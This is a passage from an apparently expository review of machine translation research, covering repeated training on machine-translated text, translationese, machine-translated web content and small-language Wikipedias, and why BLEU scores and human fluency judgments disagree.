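| | Malayalam | 22.8 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 17.8 |

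Gemma made almost all of its gains in the first round, perhaps because it learned to answer with only a translation. Llama's Hindi score dropped in the first round. In all three languages, Llama scored highest after the second round and then fell, and its Malayalam score ended below where it started. Across these two models and two smaller students, scores fell from the second round to the third in 10 of 12 model-language pairs, though four of those drops were less than a point. The final score was still above the starting score in 11 of the 12 pairs.

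The paper reports that faulty translations in one round can lower scores by 30 to 40 points, and that later rounds compound the damage. In a second version, the models learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 20 likeliest tokens at each position as well as from its finished translations. Llama then lost 3 to 7 points in the third round instead of 9 to 28. The small model would predict smaller losses, because the probabilities retain the weight the teacher gave to both *Stift* and *Pen*. But Llama's scores vary so much from round to round that chance may explain part of the difference.

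Lin, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Vocabularizing Training for Neural Machine Translation*, ran a longer experiment of ten rounds on German–English. They used each system's translations only to determine the list of word pieces available to the next system, and every system trained on the original human translations. The gains therefore don't show that repeated training on machine output helps. BLEU rose from 34.6 to 36.1, and three raters scored 100 translations from 1 to 5, with average fluency rising from 2.89 to 3.95 and adequacy from 3.21 to 4.21. The list shrank from 10,000 word pieces to 8,950 in the first round and to 8,702 by the tenth. Lin and colleagues present the smaller vocabulary as an advantage, but it also means that the machine translations used fewer different word pieces than the human ones.

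With repeated back-translation, a model that trains in both directions on its own output can learn to copy its input. A copied sentence "translates" back perfectly, so training doesn't penalize copying. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* reports that this often happened to models that could barely translate at the start. Other models learned to ignore the source sentence. Mixing in 2 to 10% randomly paired sentences prevented the copying, but larger shares made models more likely to ignore the source.

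### Machine translations on the web

When machine output returns to training data through the web, there are no fixed rounds, and nobody controls the share of real data. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how much translated text is on the web. They joined sentence pairs mined from web pages into groups of sentences that translate one another. The groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of these sentences belonged to groups with three or more languages.

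This is a share of the collection, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences in the underlying web data had any translation in the collection. Thompson and colleagues also used quality to infer which sentences came from a machine, rather than observing it directly. A version of COMET that needs no reference gave an average of 74.5 to translations in groups of two languages and 68.3 to those in groups of eight or more. In the ten languages with the least data, the average sentence belonged to a group of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten languages with the most. Machines plausibly wrote much of the web text in small languages, but the study does not give an exact share.

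Much of this text was poor before anyone translated it. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of a sample of English sentences with one translation and 40.1% of those in the largest groups. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the latter and found that most came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as tips for new boat owners. They suspect that websites publish these articles in many languages to earn advertising money.

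The web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before large language models were widely used, so the amount and quality of machine translation have probably changed since.

They also found that LASER, the tool that had matched the sentence pairs, rated machine translations as closer to the source than human translations in all seven language directions they checked. This may have inflated their estimate. Developers who collect training pairs with such a tool may also be selecting machine translations unintentionally.

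Whether this harms a later translation system depends on the direction of translation. If a machine has translated an English page into Spanish, a Spanish–English system trains with the machine's sentences as input and the human's as the target output, which amounts to accidental back-translation. An English–Spanish system is instead trained to produce the machine's sentences. In 2021, practitioners interviewed or quoted in Slator's *Machine Translation Taints Training Data* suggested that accidental back-translation had helped systems translate into English years before anyone used the technique deliberately. They expected the worst effects between two languages other than English, where nearly all the sentence pairs found online may be machine translations. They based these views on experience and error analysis, without a controlled comparison.

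Thompson and colleagues warn that such data could make language models less fluent and more prone to hallucination, but they did not train any. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small English language models on web text that Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of text originally in English.

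Models trained on original English had lower perplexity than those trained on translations. With a gigabyte of training text, the English model scored 15.3 on English web text, while the best translation-trained model, which used translations from Swedish, scored 21.0. This comparison favors the English model because its training text came from the same collection as the test. On news text the gap was smaller, with 11.8 for the English model and 13.3 for the best models trained on translations. The translations also contained fewer distinct word forms. In 100 megabytes of text, Kunz counted about 836,000 in the original English and between 351,000 and 611,000 in the translations.

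This measures a single round, with a fairly strong teacher model generating text in its strongest language. Estimates for several rounds of output passing through the web extrapolate from experiments like those of Shumailov and colleagues and from formulas like the ones above.

### Small-language Wikipedias

The share of human text is probably lowest in languages with few writers online. Wikipedia matters a great deal for these languages because developers usually regard it as high-quality text and repeat it several times in their training data.

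The Greenlandic edition is an extreme case. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* records that the committee overseeing the language editions decided to close it. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two had contributed over two decades. Most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate, and the committee found that these often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

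Larger projects have had trouble too. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors restricted several contributors paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors.

Both accounts establish that faulty translations were published, but neither reports how common they were. In the small model, an edition with one or two native writers has a $\lambda$ close to zero for most of its vocabulary, so a system trained on it has almost nothing with which to correct a repeated mistake. Showing that translation systems have learned errors from these articles would require tracing a particular error from the articles into a system trained on them. Neither the committee nor the editors attempted this.

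## Translationese and how a system learns it

A machine translation can be free of errors and still read like a translation. A student model trained on such text may translate correctly, but in sentences a native speaker would not have written.

### What the term covers

The Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the term "translationese" in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, repeat his example. English often combines an adjective with an empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened". Swedish authors prefer *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"), but translators from English write the word-for-word *en fånig sak hände* more often than those authors do. Linguists call this influence of the source language "interference".

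In *Corpus linguistics and Translation Studies*, Baker (1993) focused on "features which typically occur in translated text rather than in original utterances", excluding those caused by interference from the source language. One such feature is simplification, where translators use plainer words and sentences. Another is explicitation, where they spell out what the original left implicit, for example by turning "It rained. We stayed in" into "We stayed in because it rained." Baker treated these features as hypotheses and proposed testing them on large collections of text.

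Readers are not very good at spotting translationese. In *Translationese*, Tirkkonen-Condit asked people to tell translations from original texts, and they could not do so easily. They seemed to go by words and constructions that exist only in the target language, and took texts with many of them for originals, rightly or wrongly. Computer classifiers do much better and can also identify the source language. Kunz and colleagues note that they distinguish translations by large language models from human ones almost perfectly. A classifier can add up thousands of small differences in frequency that no reader would notice, so its success does not show that readers mind translationese.

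### Mistranslation, noise and topic

Three other things can make translated text differ from original text. The invented pairs below keep them apart.

| What differs | First sentence | Second sentence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translationese | *Sie können sich nach der Injektion schläfrig fühlen.* | *Die Injektion kann müde machen.* | Both warn of sleepiness. The first follows the English "You may feel sleepy after the injection" almost word for word. |
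| Mistranslation | *Entsorgen Sie den Stift.* | *Entsorgen Sie den Pen.* | The first names the wrong object. |
| Random noise | *Entsorgen Sie den den Pen.* | *Entsorgen Sie den Pen.* | The repeated word is a slip that follows no pattern and could occur in any text. |
| Topic | *Der Gouverneur von Ohio tritt zurück.* | *Der Ministerpräsident von Hessen tritt zurück.* | Both are natural German, but text translated from English mentions Ohio more often. |

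Differences in topic can distort a measurement. In Kunz's experiments with English text translated from 24 languages, the text translated from Telugu was unusually hard for most of the models to predict, probably because it is full of names. A 10-megabyte sample contained 45,654 names of people, compared with 24,694 in a sample of original English.

The line between translationese and mistranslation is less clear, because literal translation can cause both. Kunz and colleagues collected 600 film subtitles that OPUS-MT, a specialized translation system, had translated into unnatural Swedish. It translated "gift" in "Simone, your gift" as *gåva*, which is correct but too formal for the scene, where a Swede would say *present*. It translated "It's got good bones", said of a house, as *Den har bra ben*, which loses the meaning. *Stift* is also a literal translation of "pen".

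### Why the literal wording wins

The way systems choose their wording could make them more literal than the people they learn from. Suppose ten translators translate "You may feel sleepy after the injection" into German. Four stay close to the English and write the same sentence. The other six rephrase it, each in a different way. The literal version then makes up 40% of the translations, and each free version makes up 10%. A system that learns these proportions and always picks the most likely wording will write the literal version every time, even though most of the translators avoided it.

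The same arithmetic helped *Pen* win at 40% against six scattered errors, but here the scattered alternatives are the good translations. If this happens across many sentences, the teacher's output is more literal than its training data, and the student trains only on that output.

Kunz and colleagues found that language models lean more toward literal wording when the prompt includes the source sentence. Native speakers wrote a natural alternative to each of the 600 OPUS-MT translations, and the researchers checked which version 16 language models gave a higher probability. Without the English sentence in the prompt, the models gave the natural version a higher probability in 46% to 58% of cases. Adding the English lowered this share for every model, by 7 to 17 percentage points. Adding context as well helped somewhat. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the share was 58% without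 the English, 49% with it, and 57% with both the English and the five preceding lines of dialogue.

A stronger system avoids many of these literal translations. The annotators judged about 40% of GPT-5's translations of the same lines to be as acceptable as the human alternative, and 6% to be better. They had picked the lines because OPUS-MT translated them badly, so the figures apply to hard cases and do not measure how common translationese is.

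### A smaller vocabulary

Machine translationese also includes a loss of vocabulary. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained systems on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then used them to translate the source sentences of the same pairs. Kim and Rush made data for a student the same way, so the comparison shows what a student would be trained on in place of the human translations. The table gives the English-to-French results for phrase-based, LSTM (an older type of neural network) and Transformer (the type most current models use) systems.

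| Measure | Human translations | Phrase-based | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text outside the 2,000 most common words | 13.6% | 11.7% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| Different words per 1,000 words of the whole text | 3.02 | 1.79 | 1.56 | 2.07 |
| MTLD, a measure of variety within passages | 119.4 | 112.0 | 104.9 | 115.7 |
| Occurrences of *président* | 93,774 | 99,367 | 95,272 | 92,946 |
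| Occurrences of *présidente* | 1,490 | 496 | 291 | 617 |

The Transformer used almost a third fewer different words than the human translators over the whole text, but its MTLD score was only 3% lower. A single passage is therefore nearly as varied as in the human translations, and the loss is mostly in rare words. For example, the Transformer wrote the masculine form of "president" about as often as the human translators did, but the rarer feminine form less than half as often.

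Vanmassenhove and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly each word's forms occur. Entropy is zero if a word always has the same form. For *président*, entropy fell from 0.181 in the human translations to 0.139 in the Transformer's. The average over all French words with at least two forms fell much less, from 0.752 to 0.731.

The human side of this data also contains translations, because members of the parliament speak many languages. The figures therefore measure what the machine lost beyond any simplification by human translators. Some of that loss can be useful, since a medical leaflet should use one word for the pen throughout. Vanmassenhove and colleagues accept that specialist text may need consistency more than variety. They worry more about lost word forms, because a system that seldom writes *présidente* will sometimes get the grammar wrong.

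The gap may have narrowed since 2021. In the Swedish subtitles, distinct words made up 33.0% of all words for OPUS-MT, 34.8% for GPT-5 and 35.0% for the human alternatives. But each version has fewer than 4,000 words, which is too few to reveal a loss of rare words like the one in the parliamentary data.

### Translationese in human training data

Human translators also write translationese, including in the reference translations that researchers use for testing. A student trained on human translations will learn some of it, so the objection to forward translation depends on how much more translationese the student learns from machine translations.

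Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, measured translationese in both the output of language models and the human translations that such models train on. They collected 200 English documents from news, science, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site, and 100 German documents from news and the same site. Five language models translated the English into Chinese and the German into English. Three professional translators marked every stretch of text that sounded unnatural because it followed the source too literally. They labelled mistranslations and omissions separately.

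GPT-4 did only slightly better than much smaller models when translating from German to English, and slightly worse than the best of them when translating from English to Chinese. The translators marked 21% of its English text and 20% of its Chinese text, compared with 23% and 18% for ALMA-13B, a smaller model specialized in translation. Most of the marked passages had unnatural sentence structure, and fewer had unnatural phrases. A typical phrase error was in "cats suffer night blindness", where a model used a Chinese verb for suffering that speakers do not normally use for diseases.

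Asking for a natural style in the prompt had little effect. The marked share of GPT-4's Chinese text fell from 20% to 17%, but the share for its English text stayed at 21%, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse in both languages. Having GPT-4 translate first and then polish its own translation worked better, lowering the shares to 14% for Chinese and 19% for English.

The same translators annotated 500 examples from ALMA's training data, which consists of human translations made for benchmarks and competitions. They marked more than a fifth of the text as translationese in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. For the models' translated documents, the figures were 45% and 51%, respectively. The models' figures are higher, but they are based on whole documents rather than single sentences, so the difference is not enough to show that the models amplified the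 translationese in their training data.

### Three sets of targets for the same sentences

Li and colleagues then ran a direct test. They took about 31,600 sentence pairs from ALMA's training data, set aside a tenth for validation, and made three versions of the target side. The first kept the human translations. For the second, GPT-4 translated the source sentences from scratch, which is forward translation with a strong teacher. For the third, GPT-4 polished the human translations with the source sentences as input too. Li and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model on each version, and three translators ranked the resulting models' translations from most natural (1) to least natural (3). COMET-QE is the version of COMET that needs no reference translation.

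| Measure | Direction | Human targets | GPT-4 translations | Polished human targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (lower is better) | English–Chinese | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| | German–English | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| COMET-QE (higher is better) | English–Chinese | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| | German–English | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Perplexity, single sentences | English–Chinese | 103.3 | 104.9 | 90.0 |
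| | German–English | 84.2 | 88.1 | 72.7 |
| Perplexity, documents | English–Chinese | 13.8 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| | German–English | 15.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 |

Training on GPT-4's translations instead of human ones raised COMET-QE but barely changed naturalness. The ranks were slightly better, and perplexity was slightly worse in three of four comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that machine-written targets necessarily teach more translationese than human ones.

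It is also a disappointing result for forward translation, because GPT-4 can write natural Chinese and English and its translations passed little of that ability on. The polished targets did, although GPT-4 had written those too. What mattered was whether GPT-4 translated a sentence or edited an existing translation. For a German sentence about guitar amplifiers, the student with human targets wrote that they "wait with an authenticity". The student of GPT-4's translations wrote "offer an authenticity", and the student with polished targets wrote "deliver a level of authenticity". (The first version is also a mistranslation, since the German verb *aufwarten mit* means "to offer".)

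The two sets of GPT-4 targets differ in both task and prompt wording, since only the polishing prompt asked for fluent and typical language. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the same request did little to improve GPT-4's own translations. The three translators agreed fairly well on the ranking, with a Kendall's tau between 0.55 and 0.75 for each pair (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

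A developer who has no human translations to polish could have the teacher polish its own translations instead. This made GPT-4's output more natural, though only slightly from German into English. Li and colleagues did not train a student on such translations. When they extended the test to translation from English into German, Russian, Czech and Icelandic, training on polished human translations improved both COMET-QE and perplexity in all four languages, but they report no human rankings for these.

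### The limits of perplexity

Most of this evidence beyond the human rankings relies on perplexity, which Li and colleagues computed with Llama 3.1 on the translation alone. They found that translations with more marked text tended to have higher perplexity, more clearly in Chinese than in English. Literal phrasing can raise perplexity. For example, "gain more quality of life", a literal translation from German, has a perplexity of 620.5, compared with 27.6 for the set phrase "improve the quality of life".

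But different kinds of translationese affect perplexity differently. Interference tends to raise it, because unusual constructions are hard to predict, while simplification should lower it, because common words in plain sentences are easy to predict. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, makes this second point about professional translations, whose conventional style can give them lower perplexity than livelier original text.

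Interference may also be easy for a model to predict if the model was trained on enough translated text. Kunz tested AI Sweden's version of Llama 3, which had further training on Scandinavian text. For "I enjoy drawing", the model gave a lower perplexity to *Jag njuter av att rita*, which uses the dictionary equivalent of "enjoy", than to *Jag tycker om att rita*, which Swedes would normally say.

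Length also affects perplexity. Kunz took 967 pairs of translationese and natural Swedish from a popular book on the subject. The model gave the natural sentence the lower perplexity in only 49% of them, no better than chance. When she kept only pairs of equal length in which the natural version was clearly better, the share rose to 82%. Li and colleagues' figures show a similar effect, with the same student scoring about 14 on documents and about 100 on single sentences.

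These problems matter most for their filtering test. Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to compute the perplexity of every human target, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained Llama 3.1 on the rest. Removing up to 40% of the examples made the student's translations more natural, as measured by lower perplexity. Removing 20% also improved COMET-QE, while removing too many made both worse. The model that measured naturalness had also chosen the training data, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Without human rankings, it is hard to say how much of it readers would notice. On medical leaflets such a filter could do harm, because a correct but rare term like *Durchstechflasche* raises the perplexity of its sentence.

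### What models learn from translated text

The models that Kunz trained only on translated English were worse at predicting original English than the model trained on original text. Training them on ten times as much text lowered their perplexity but did not close the gap.

On grammar, the model trained on original English did best only with more data. The test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. With 100 megabytes of text, the model trained on original English scored 67.1%, slightly below three models trained on translations. With a gigabyte, it scored 75.4%, and the next best model, trained on text translated from Swedish, scored 74.4%.

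Traces of the source language remained after both translation and training. Models trained on translations from grammatically similar languages were somewhat better at predicting each other's text, so Kunz speaks of "dialects" of translationese. The correlation between similarity and perplexity is weak, at about −0.25, and she did not separate the grammar of the source languages from the topics of the texts. Still, the result suggests that interference is systematic. If every German target is translated from an English leaflet, the targets all lean toward English in the same way, and training a student model on them cannot average that out.

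The better Gemma 3 translated a language into English in a separate test, the lower the perplexity of the model trained on translations from that language, with correlations of −0.80 or stronger. Translation quality did not predict the grammar scores, but similarity between the source language and English did with a gigabyte of text, with a correlation of 0.61.

Adapting a finished system means further training a model that has already learned the language. The closest evidence here comes from Kunz's work on instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and answers. For Swedish, developers usually machine-translate these examples from English, so the model learns to write forward-translated answers after it has learned Swedish from ordinary text. Kunz tested AI Sweden's model, which was tuned on data translated by GPT-3.5, and a small model that she trained on 25 billion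 tokens of Swedish and then tuned on 456,780 translated conversations. The table shows how often each model preferred the better sentence of a pair, where guessing would give 50%.

| Better sentence | AI Sweden, 8 billion parameters: before tuning | After | Small model, 135 million: before tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural wording, not translationese | 82.1% | 59.7% | 69.4% | 50.0% |
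| Correct idiom | 94.1% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 68.4% |
| Correct choice of word | 90.2% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| No missing or swapped words | 98.6% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

The larger model kept almost all of its grammar but lost most of its preference for natural wording. In the small model, much of the loss came early in tuning, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. This happened even though Gemma, the teacher that produced the small model's data, was instructed to write natural, idiomatic Swedish, and a check of 20 translated conversations found little obvious translationese. These results weaken one defense of adapting to forward translations, that a short round of training leaves earlier knowledge in place, because such training may preserve grammar and still change style.

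Kunz did not tune a model on answers first written in Swedish, so other features of the tuning data may explain part of the drop. She notes that the answers are formal and technical, while many of the natural alternatives are typical of speech. Kunz and colleagues' results for other models on nearly the same test support this doubt. Four Gemma 3 models also lost 7 to 12 points after instruction tuning, though their tuning data may have included translations. The original Llama 3 gained 2 points, but its preference for natural Swedish was already weak before tuning, at 57%. AI Sweden's model lost 22 points, more than any of the others, which is consistent with translated data adding to any effect of instruction tuning itself.

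## What human judges prefer, and why BLEU disagrees

The case against adapting systems to forward translations assumes that people notice the effect on the output. For text first written in French, the main experiment on this question found that a system trained with forward translations had the best BLEU scores on most test sets, but that native speakers found its English less fluent than that of two other systems. Much of this disagreement between BLEU and human judges comes from how researchers build their test sets.

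### Which side of a test pair came first

In every pair of test sentences, someone wrote one side first and someone else translated it. For a French–English system there are two possibilities:

| Kind of pair | French input | English reference |
|---|---|---|
| Source-original | first written in French | a human translation |
| Target-original | a human translation | first written in English |

People mostly use translation systems on source-original text, such as a leaflet its manufacturer wrote in English. The reference for such text is always a translation, so it tends to contain translationese. A system that follows the source closely will often make the same choices as a translator who also followed it closely, while a freer translation loses BLEU points even if it reads better.

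The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) publishes the test sets that most researchers use. For years it used the same sentence pairs in both directions, so each set mixed source-original and target-original sentences. Human judges tended to rate translations of target-original sentences higher, which suggested that translated input is easier to translate. In 2019 WMT's news task switched to source-original sentences only, which removed the translated inputs but made every reference a translation. WMT still takes its documents from authentic sources and adds professional reference translations, according to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026).

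### The French–English experiments

Bogoychev and Sennrich split six WMT test sets by original language. They trained a baseline system on 35.8 million French–English sentence pairs. To this data they added forward translations of 46.1 million French news sentences for a second system, and back-translations of 49.8 million English news sentences for a third. The table gives average BLEU scores from the 2019 version of their paper.

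| Training data | Source-original | Target-original |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made pairs only | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| With forward translations | 36.3 | 32.0 |
| With back-translations | 33.3 | 37.4 |

Forward translation scored highest on all six source-original sets in this version, and on five of the six in the 2020 revision. Back-translation scored highest on every target-original set, but its average on source-original text was below the baseline's.

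One of their examples shows how BLEU can punish a good translation. The French sentence is *Espérons que cela ne sera pas le cas*, and the reference is "Let us hope that this is not the case." BLEU takes the shares of a translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, and computes

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $p_n$ is the share for sequences of $n$ words and $B$ is a penalty for output that is too short. Counting the full stop as a word gives these results:

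| System | Translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Let us hope that will not be the case. | 8/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 39 |
| Forward translation | Let us hope that this will not be the case. | 9/11 | 6/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 48 |
| Back-translation | Hopefully that won't happen. | 2/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

The third translation is correct and is probably what an English speaker would say, but it shares only "that" and the full stop with the reference. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where one such sentence matters little but many can lower the score by several points.

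Some of back-translation's losses were due to real errors, though. The back-translation system tended to add "he said" after quotations, and it sometimes copied confusing French input instead of translating it. The forward-translation system never copied the French on source-original text.

### What the native speakers said

For the 2020 revision, four native speakers of English rated translations of 1,008 sentences. On their fluency scale, 3 means "non-native English" and 4 means "good English". On source-original text, the system with back-translations averaged 4.05 for fluency, the baseline 3.87 and the system with forward translations 3.60. The three systems did not differ significantly in adequacy.

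The comparison with the baseline matters most for the objection. Adding 46 million forward-translated sentences to the baseline's human-made pairs made the system's English less natural, even though it raised BLEU by about two points.

The 2019 version had reported something different. Its main author rated all 1,008 sentences himself, on scales from 0 to 5:

| Training data | Fluency: source-original | Fluency: target-original | Adequacy: source-original | Adequacy: target-original |
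|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made pairs only | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.01 | 3.88 |
| With forward translations | 4.44 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 4.15 |
| With back-translations | 4.43 | 4.61 | 4.12 | 4.30 |

On target-original sentences, back-translation was significantly better than forward translation in both fluency and adequacy. On source-original sentences, the two were nearly equal in fluency, and the differences among all three systems could easily be due to chance. Bogoychev and Sennrich concluded at the time that both methods helped about equally, with back-translation slightly better in fluency.

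Between the two versions, forward translation went from slightly above the baseline in source-original fluency to clearly below it. Both the judges and the rating scale had changed. In 2019, a 3 for fluency meant major grammatical mistakes and a 4 meant minor ones, so a stilted sentence with perfect grammar could get full marks. In 2020, judges were instructed to rate how natural a sentence sounds, and the phrase "non-native English" in their instructions comes close to describing translationese.

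If the new scale caused most of the change, the two results are compatible, and forward translation made the English less natural but left the grammar intact. Kunz found the same pattern when she tuned Swedish language models on translated data. But no one had the same judges use both scales, so the change may also come from the difference in judges.

### Separating topic from style

Forward translation could raise BLEU on source-original text by teaching the system to translate the subjects that such text covers, which would be a better reason for the gain than literal style. For example, French newspapers cover different subjects from English-language ones, such as local elections in Quebec, and a system trained on translated French news learns to translate them.

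To compare the two effects, Bogoychev and Sennrich trained one English language model on original English news and another on machine translations of French news. They measured each model's perplexity on four kinds of English text. They normalized perplexity by the number of sentences, so the figures are not comparable with perplexities per token.

| English test text | Topics | Style | Model of original English | Model of translated English |
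|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | English news | original | 101.9 | 118.7 |
| English translated into French by people and back by machine | English news | translated | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| French translated by machine | French news | translated | 102.3 | 94.4 |
| French translated by people | French news | translated | 114.0 | 111.9 |

The second row is the most informative because the text's style should favor the model of translated English, while its topic should favor the other model. The two models predicted the text almost equally well, and Bogoychev and Sennrich concluded that both effects are present and roughly balance each other.

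Their French results suggest that a third effect was involved. They tested two language models on French that people had translated from English. One was trained on original French news and the other on machine translations of English news, so both topic and style should have favored the second. Yet the first predicted the text better, at 114.0 against 118.0. A likely reason is that the machine translations contained many random errors. If such errors also hurt the English model trained on translations, style matters more than the near tie suggests.

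In another test, they trained a translation system on synthetic pairs alone and had it label each sentence with its original language. It labelled 89.4% of the source-original test sentences correctly but only about half of the target-original ones, or about 70% overall. It had never seen a human translation in training, so it must have picked up some real difference between French and English news. This test doesn't show whether that difference is in topic or style either.

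### Problems with the design

The random errors come from sampling, which Bogoychev and Sennrich used instead of the usual beam search to generate all their synthetic text. In back-translation, these errors appear in the input, where earlier work had found that they can even help, but in forward translation they appear in the output the student learns to produce. A student can average out some random errors, but the setup still favored back-translation over forward translation.

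The teacher was also an older and weaker type of network than the students, and the judges rated only one system trained with forward translations. Their low ratings may therefore reflect that system more than the method. The translators in Li and colleagues' study found no such loss in students trained on GPT-4's translations.

Agreement between the judges was also low. Kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.16 for fluency and 0.26 for adequacy. This is a common problem, and *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) attributes it partly to differences in judges' skill, training, motivation and leniency. Random disagreement does not favor one system over another, and it partly cancels out over hundreds of ratings. But noisy ratings can easily hide a real difference, so the disagreement weakens the finding on adequacy more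 than the one on fluency.

The adequacy ratings are also weakened because the judges compared each translation with the English reference, not the French source, and some references were poor. One reference translates *entrée en lice*, an expression for entering a contest, here an election, as "entry into the lists". A judge who trusted this reference might mark down a translation that expressed the meaning clearly.

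Finally, Bogoychev and Sennrich did not adapt a finished system. A short round of training on synthetic pairs alone could cause a larger or smaller loss of fluency, and we cannot tell which from these ratings.

### Professional translators and back-translation

A larger study gives stronger evidence that BLEU and human judges disagree. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019; published in 2020) compared systems trained only on human-made pairs with systems also trained on back-translations. Professional translators saw the source sentence and rated how correct and complete each translation was. The human scores in the table are in standard deviations from each rater's average.

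| Test sentences | Direction | BLEU: pairs only | BLEU: with back-translations | Human score: pairs only | Human score: with back-translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original | English–German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| | German–English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| | English–Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| | Russian–English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| Target-original | English–German | 31.3 | 38.9 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
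| | German–English | 43.0 | 48.7 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| | English–Russian | 40.5 | 50.6 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| | Russian–English | 31.8 | 40.3 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The translators preferred the systems with back-translations in all eight comparisons. BLEU fell on source-original text in three of the four directions. It rose by 6 to 10 points on target-original text, although the translators saw no more improvement there than on source-original text.

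One possible explanation was that systems trained on translated input do better when the test input is also a translation. To check this, Edunov and colleagues had the references translated back into the source language, giving them a translated version of each natural input. BLEU rose by similar amounts for both types of system. For English–German, it rose from 33.7 to 39.7 without back-translations in training and from 32.3 to 39.2 with them. Since translated input is easier for both systems, it cannot explain a gain that only one of them shows.

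They also changed the references and left everything else alone. For the target-original sentences, they replaced the original text with a human translation of the same input. The systems' outputs and the human ratings stayed exactly the same, but back-translation's lead in BLEU shrank or disappeared:

| Direction | Lead with original text as reference | Lead with a translation as reference |
|---|---|---|
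| English–German | +7.6 | +2.3 |
| German–English | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| English–Russian | +10.1 | +0.9 |
| Russian–English | +8.5 | −5.7 |

This is the most direct evidence that references bias BLEU. Changing the references changed the difference between the systems' scores by 5 to 14 points, which is more than most of the gains reported for forward translation. Those gains come from comparing other kinds of systems, so their bias may be smaller. Even so, a rise of one or two points on source-original text is weak evidence of a better translation.

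Edunov and colleagues attribute the translators' preference to fluency. Native speakers compared 100 pairs of translations in each of three directions without seeing the source. They found the version from the system with back-translations more fluent 50 times and the other version 33 times for English–German, 37 against 21 for English–Russian, and 28 against 16 for German–English, where most comparisons were ties. (The published counts do not all add up to 100.)

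Language models gave similar evidence. Edunov and colleagues trained one on the German output of each English–German system. The two models predicted human translations about equally well, with perplexities of 36.8 with back-translations and 37.2 without. On text first written in German, the perplexities were 57.4 and 82.2. The system with back-translations thus wrote German much closer to natural text, but this difference could not be detected using translations as references. Edunov and colleagues suggest reporting the perplexity of the output alongside BLEU, using a single language model trained on separate text.

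Their results show that judges prefer systems trained on more natural target text, which forward translation can supply only if the teacher's output is natural. But they did not train any system on forward translations, so the results don't show that forward translation makes output less fluent.

### Rewriting the references

If translationese in the references makes BLEU disagree with human judges, more natural references should reduce the disagreement. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) tested this with WMT German references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible without changing the meaning.

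The ordinary reference for the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" is *Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, da Kirchen in Harlem Probleme haben*, which follows the English order. One paraphrase, *Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen*, reverses the order and means "The problems in Harlem's churches silence the bells of St. Martin".

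Using paraphrased references changed how BLEU ranked the best systems. Of the seven systems that human judges rated highest in 2019, Microsoft Research Asia's had the highest BLEU score with ordinary references, 46.0, but the judges ranked it fourth. They ranked Facebook's system first, though it scored only 43.6. With paraphrased references, Facebook's system scored 15.1 and Microsoft's 14.2. Across all 22 systems from 2019, Kendall's tau between BLEU and the human ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and on the 2018 systems it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. Adding a second ordinary translation as a reference raised the 2019 figure only to 0.75, presumably because both translations are literal in the same ways.

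Freitag and colleagues also examined which four-word sequences in Facebook's output matched the references, counting punctuation marks as words. With ordinary references, the most frequent match was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With paraphrased references, matches were much rarer and usually carried content, such as "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

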